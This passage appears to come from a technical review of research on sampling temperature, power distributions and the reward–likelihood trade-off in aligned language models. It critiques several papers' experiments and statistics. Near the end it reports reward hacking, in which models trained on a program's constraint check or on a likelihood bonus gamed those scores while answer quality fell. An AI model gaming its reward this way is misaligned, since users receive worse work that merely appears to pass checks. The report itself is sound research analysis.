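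Their example has the strings ab, ba and bb with weights 0.40, 0.25 and 0.25. The printed weights add up to 0.90, but rescaling them does not affect the comparison. Ordinary sampling produces ab 44% of the time. At α = 2, the power distribution raises this to 56%, while local temperature lowers it to 39%. If this were an aligned model and only ab had a positive reward, halving the temperature would raise average reward under global normalization and lower it under local normalization.

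*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that, in general, local temperature gives a string the probability p(y)^α divided by the product of the normalizers at each step, so it matches the power distribution only if that product is the same for every string. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) starts from local temperature and multiplies each token's probability by a factor for the quality of its possible continuations. *Power-SMC* (2026) generates many candidate texts in parallel and gives them importance weights, which correct for the difference between each text's probability of being drawn and its probability under the power distribution.

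These weights measure the gap directly. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, tracked them for 64 candidates at α = 4, a temperature of 0.25. Within 64 tokens, the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted candidates that would be as informative) fell from 64 to about 8. The weights in this method are products of the local normalizers, so local and global temperature already differed greatly on short stretches of text. The gap is probably smaller at 0.5, the lowest temperature that Tan and colleagues tested.

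Accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Karan and Du reported that Qwen2.5-7B solved 62.8% of the competition problems in MATH500 with low-temperature sampling and 70.6% with their Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which is meant to draw from the power distribution and works by repeatedly regenerating the end of a text from a random position. But Talwar and colleagues found that such samplers do not reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. Instead, they search for likely texts, much as best-of-n selection does, and changing α has little effect.

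Talwar and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models to match the power distribution more closely. At α = 4, the results compare with local low-temperature sampling as follows:

| Model | MATH500, local | MATH500, fine-tuned | GPQA, local | GPQA, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75.4% | 78.4% | 35.1% | 41.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 41.7% | 43.6% | 29.4% | 29.2% |

GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. There are no figures for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B because fine-tuning made its answers very short. The power distribution favours short texts because they have higher total probability, so a globally cooled model can raise its average log p by writing less.

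The fine-tuning method also provides a counterexample to any general trade-off between reward and likelihood. Talwar and colleagues show that the power distribution is the exact optimum of the usual alignment objective when the reward is β(α − 1) × log p(y), so it is an aligned model in the sense of Proposition 1. In every corpus sampled from it, average reward is a fixed positive multiple of average prior log-probability, so the two always increase or decrease together.

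### A rule for local temperature

The covariance rule extends to local temperature with one more term, again by a calculation that is not in the paper. Let S(y) be the sum of the model's next-token entropies along the string y. Starting from τ = 1, local cooling changes the average of any quantity f at the rate

Cov(f, log q+(y) + S(y))

The global rule is the same but has no S(y) term. Long texts and texts with many uncertain steps have a low log q+ and a high S(y), so the two terms partly cancel in the local rule. Local cooling therefore affects length much less than global cooling does, and its effect on reward can have the opposite sign.

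A developer can estimate this rate before trying a new setting by sampling several texts per prompt at τ = 1 and recording each text's reward, its log-probability under the model that generated it, and S. For a trained model, the model's own log q replaces log q+, so the estimate requires neither β nor Z. The covariances must be calculated within each prompt and then averaged across prompts, because temperature changes the probabilities of the answers to a prompt but not which prompts people send. The estimate holds for small changes in temperature, but a large change requires new samples because the covariances shift as the temperature falls.

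Karan and Du's results on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4-turbo judges answers to everyday requests, suggest that the sign of the effect varies between models. Low-temperature sampling raised Phi-3.5-mini-instruct's score from 14.82 to 18.15 but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 7.05 to 5.29. Neither model was trained on the judge's score as its reward, so this is only indirect evidence about the trade-off.

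## Measuring the trade-off in toy data and real models

Tan and colleagues tested the trade-off on an artificial distribution and two aligned language models. Each time, they found a strong negative correlation between average prior log-probability and average reward. The meaning of these correlations depends on how the researchers built the corpora.

### The toy experiment

The artificial distribution has 1,000 objects that stand in for strings. Tan and colleagues drew the aligned model's probabilities at random from a Dirichlet distribution, with settings that put most of the probability on a small share of the objects. They made the prior by transforming these probabilities and adding noise, and defined the reward as log(q+/p), which corresponds to β = 1 and log Z = 0. They tuned the noise and the transformation until more probable objects tended to have higher reward, with a rank correlation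 of 0.43.

They then built 1,000 corpora of 100,000 draws each, using a resampling method called causal bootstrapping to spread the corpora evenly over ten bands of average prior log-probability. Among the corpora in the typical set, average log-probability and average reward had a correlation of −0.92.

This result follows almost entirely from the set-up. The typical set contains only corpora with nearly the same average log q+, which lie close to a line of slope −β (here −1), and the bands spread them along that line. The experiment illustrates the algebra correctly, but it can't show that the trade-off appears in corpora drawn in the usual way. Those would probably have shown a positive correlation, as the single objects do.

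The paper also reports a 10⁸⁴-fold difference between the median probabilities of corpora inside and outside the typical set. The log-probabilities are −500,523 and −500,718, a gap of 195 nats (units of the natural logarithm), or about 0.002 nats per draw. With the paper's Dirichlet settings, log q+ has a variance of about 1.4 across draws, so the log-probability of an ordinary corpus of this size has a standard deviation of about 380 nats. Two such corpora sampled from the aligned model would usually differ by more than 195 nats by chance alone.

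### The Llama 2 experiment

For the main experiment, Tan and colleagues used models with seven billion parameters, based on Llama 2, that Rando and Tramèr had released in 2024. The set consists of a prior, a reward model and an RLHF model, and the last two learned from a dataset about helpfulness. The experiment had four steps:

1. Choose 1,000 prompts at random from the helpfulness dataset.
2. For each sampling setting, generate two answers per prompt, which gives 2,000 texts. A setting combines an adaptor with a temperature of 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 or 1.5. The paper counts 25 settings and so 50,000 texts.
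3. Record every text's log-probability under the prior and its reward.
4. For each setting, build 2,000 corpora by drawing 200,000 texts with replacement from that setting's 2,000, using Metropolis–Hastings to correct for local normalization.

Resampling was necessary because generating thousands of separate corpora would have taken too much computation. Average log-probability and average reward had a correlation of −0.93 across the resulting 50,000 corpora, while log-probability and reward had a rank correlation of +0.38 across the 50,000 single texts.

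Higher temperatures gave lower average log-probability and higher average reward. At a temperature of 1, every adaptor gave higher average log-probability and lower average reward than ancestral sampling. Both findings match the paper's predictions. The results were similar without the Metropolis–Hastings correction.

### Simpson's paradox and the sampling setting

Tan and colleagues took the idea of a Simpson's paradox from *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024), which measures a translation's accuracy by the probability of the source sentence given the translation, and its fluency by the probability of the translation on its own. One of its examples is translating "I issued you a refund of the book" into German. A version with the everyday verb *gab* ("gave") has log-probabilities of −56 for fluency and −10.8 for accuracy.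 A version with the more exact but formal *stellte … aus* ("issued") has −70 and −6.4.

Lim and colleagues found that accuracy and fluency correlate negatively among translations of most individual source sentences. When they pooled all the sentences in each of three collections, the correlations were positive (0.625, 0.685 and 0.675). Their explanation for the negative correlation resembles the argument from typical sets. Good translations of one sentence all have a high probability given the source, and that probability is proportional to accuracy times fluency. If this product is roughly constant, more accurate translations must be less fluent.

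The signs are reversed in the Llama data, where the correlation is positive across single texts and negative across corpora. The groups are also source sentences in the translation study but sampling settings in the Llama data, because each Llama corpus contains texts from just one setting. The corpus-level correlation therefore mostly compares settings, while the string-level correlation pools texts from all of them.

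The covariance of reward and log-probability over the pooled texts equals the average covariance within settings plus the covariance between the settings' averages. The covariance between the averages is negative here. If the pooled covariance is positive, like the rank correlation, then more likely texts must on average have higher reward within a setting. A developer who keeps one setting and draws many large samples should therefore see no trade-off, and may see a weak positive relationship. Tan and colleagues could check this with their existing data by calculating the correlation separately within each setting's 2,000 corpora.

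The −0.93 describes how the two averages in one model change with the setting. It doesn't follow from Proposition 1, because each setting has its own constant.

### Weaknesses of the Llama measurements

The 50,000 corpora contain much less information than 50,000 independent corpora would, because all 2,000 corpora for a setting are drawn from the same 2,000 texts. Each corpus averages 200,000 draws, so the corpora cluster tightly around that setting's average. The uncertainty about the average is roughly ten times the spread of the cluster, because it depends on the 2,000 texts that the model generated.

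In effect, the correlation compares 25 cluster centres. If the centres were independent, a correlation of −0.93 would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.97 to −0.85, so the negative relationship would still be clear. But if temperature causes most of the differences between them, there are closer to five independent points, and the interval widens to between almost −1 and −0.27.

The paper's description also contains two inconsistencies. It refers to five adaptors but lists six: top-k with k = 30 and k = 50, nucleus sampling with thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95, η sampling and locally typical sampling. Six adaptors at five temperatures would make 30 settings, not 25. The paper also states that nucleus sampling gave lower average reward at 0.95 than at 0.90, and calls this expected. Its theory predicts the opposite, since a threshold of 0.90 removes more unlikely tokens and should lead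 to higher log-probability and lower reward. As reported, reward was highest with no truncation (ancestral sampling), lowest with mild truncation (0.95) and in between with stronger truncation (0.90). The two thresholds may have been swapped in the text.

The acceptance rate of over 95% for every adaptor is surprisingly high. If the log ratio of a text's global score to its local probability is roughly normally distributed, a 95% acceptance rate requires a standard deviation of only about 0.09 across texts. The log ratio is a sum of contributions from each token. With nucleus sampling at 0.90, a standard deviation of 0.03 per token would give 0.3 over 100 independent tokens, and an acceptance rate of about 83%. Low temperatures should produce much more variation. The results are safer to read as evidence about ordinary local sampling, for which the paper reports the same pattern.

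Length could explain much of the correlation, since longer texts nearly always have lower total log-probability. If the RLHF model writes longer answers at higher temperatures, and the reward model prefers longer answers, reward will rise as log-probability falls even if the wording is no less predictable. Lim and colleagues point out the same problem in their data, where a longer sentence has a lower fluency score even if it is idiomatic. Tan and colleagues do not control for length. A simple test would be to compare settings by log-probability per token, or to compare only texts of similar length.

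The string-level correlation of +0.38 is harder to interpret because it compares answers to different prompts, and rewards can include an arbitrary offset for each prompt. If every setting used the same prompts, these offsets largely cancel when we compare settings, but they do not cancel in this correlation. A better measure would compare the two answers that a setting produced for each prompt and count how often the likelier one has the higher reward.

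That count would also help explain why reward rose with temperature. This rise conflicts with the covariance rule if likelier answers to the same prompt have higher reward. The rise and the rule can be reconciled if the +0.38 comes mainly from differences between prompts, if local and global temperature have different effects, or if the trained model is far from the ideal q+.

The paper reports the correlation but not the slope. Proposition 1 implies a slope of −β for corpora with the same constant, but a correlation of −0.93 is compatible with any negative slope. The slope also matters more in practice because it shows how much reward changes with log-probability.

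### The DPO experiment

Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with a DPO model based on Mistral 7B. Its training data, the Multifaceted Collection, has 192,000 examples of preferences about style, informativeness and harmlessness. The correlation between reward and likelihood was −0.97 across corpora and again positive across single texts.

DPO has no separate reward model, so the paper uses the implicit reward without its constant. It writes this reward as q+(y)/p(y), presumably a slip for log(q+(y)/p(y)). Either way, the experiment correlates log p(y) with a reward that itself depends on p(y). With the logarithm, the reward is log q+(y) − log p(y), so it falls whenever log p(y) rises by more than log q+(y) does.

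A negative correlation was still not guaranteed. Lowering the temperature normally raises average log q+ as well, and if log q+ rose faster than log p, the implicit reward would rise too. The negative correlation therefore means that average log p changed more than average log q+ between settings. Answer length could again explain this. In text from the aligned model, log(q+/p) is positive on average and accumulates over tokens, while log p becomes more negative. Longer answers then have a higher implicit reward and a lower prior log-probability, whether or not people prefer them.

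The experiment confirms that the pattern is not specific to Llama 2 or RLHF. It provides no independent evidence about quality, because its only scores for the texts come from the two models being compared.

### Later evidence on temperature

Later studies disagree about whether higher temperatures help aligned models. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest support for the Llama result. It compares models trained by reinforcement learning with models trained only to make their next-token distributions less uncertain. On four mathematics benchmarks, higher temperatures often improved the accuracy of the reinforcement learning models but steadily reduced the accuracy of the others.

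Gao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning promotes useful tokens that had low probability under the original model. Many of these tokens end up in the middle of the ranking, where a higher temperature makes them more likely to be sampled. Training for lower uncertainty instead raises the probability of tokens that already ranked highest, so always choosing the most probable token works well. This explanation is a hypothesis, and they measured accuracy on problems with known answers rather than a preference reward.

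Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a weaker effect. Their reinforcement-learning model performed about equally well across temperatures, while the base model got worse above 1.0, where its text became less coherent. An aligned model may therefore tolerate higher temperatures without benefiting from them.

Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, reports the opposite of the Llama result for open-ended text. Raising the temperature of a single model made its answers more diverse but reduced their quality. The thesis uses reward as a measure of quality. Karan and Du's results on everyday requests were mixed.

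These studies use different models, tasks and scores, so their results do not directly contradict one another. They show that raising an aligned model's sampling temperature does not always raise its reward. Under the covariance rule, reward can rise or fall with temperature, depending on how reward and likelihood vary together among the model's answers.

### Do people prefer likelier text?

The sign of that covariance depends partly on human preferences. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people have a "typicality bias", a tendency to prefer familiar text even when it's no better. They model the reward as

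r(y) = true usefulness + α × log p(y) + noise

where p is a base model and a positive α means that raters favour likelier text. To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured each answer's average log-likelihood per token under two large base models. The estimates were 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

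A positive α makes reward and prior log-probability more likely to rise together. It also sharpens the aligned model. Putting this reward into the formula for q+ gives

q+(y) ∝ p(y)^γ × exp(true usefulness/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

so among equally useful answers, the aligned model behaves like the prior at a temperature of 1/γ.

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-likelihood per token, but log p(y) in the formula is the total, so α must be divided by the answer's length. For answers of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 becomes 0.0057, and with β = 0.1, γ is only about 1.06. Without this conversion, γ would be 6.7, equivalent to a temperature of 0.15. The data support the direction of the bias much better than they support strong sharpening. The pairs also match only on correctness, so raters may have preferred the likelier answers because they were clearer or more relevant.

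Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can also favour text that is likely under the prior. Yue and colleagues generated 16 answers to each of two AIME 2024 mathematics competition problems with a base model, and another 16 to each with its trained version. Under the base model, the trained model's answers had about the same likelihood per token as the more likely of the base model's own answers. In this tiny sample, training for reward seems to have gone along with higher likelihood per token.

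These results don't show that likelihood is a good reward in itself. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow requests with added constraints that a program can check, such as a required word count. When the program's check was the only reward, the models satisfied more constraints but answered the requests worse. Across five model configurations, the average quality rating given by GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on a ten-point scale. The answers also became less likely under the original model given the request without the constraints.

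The obvious remedy is to reward that likelihood too. Yoon and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-1.7B, giving a larger bonus for a higher average log-likelihood per token. They compared this with their own method, CALIF, which gives a fixed bonus only if the likelihood falls within a range set by the original model's answers with and without the constraints.

| Qwen3-1.7B | Constraints satisfied | Quality | Log-likelihood per token | Length in tokens | Approximate total log-likelihood |
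|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 | −730 |
| Program's verdict only | 41% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 | −900 |
| Plus direct likelihood bonus | 37% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 | −1,140 |
| CALIF | 29% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 | −780 |

The direct bonus more than halved the average surprise per token, but quality dropped below even that of the model trained without it. The model had learned to write long, repetitive answers, in which each token is easy to predict from the ones before. Researchers had found this "likelihood trap" in sampling in 2020, and here training produced it. CALIF kept quality at its original level but satisfied fewer constraints than the other two methods.

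The last column is only a rough estimate of the total log-likelihood, because it multiplies the average length by the average log-likelihood per token. Even so, it shows that the result depends heavily on the measure. The direct bonus made answers much more likely under the original model when measured per token, but less likely when measured by the total, as Tan and colleagues do.
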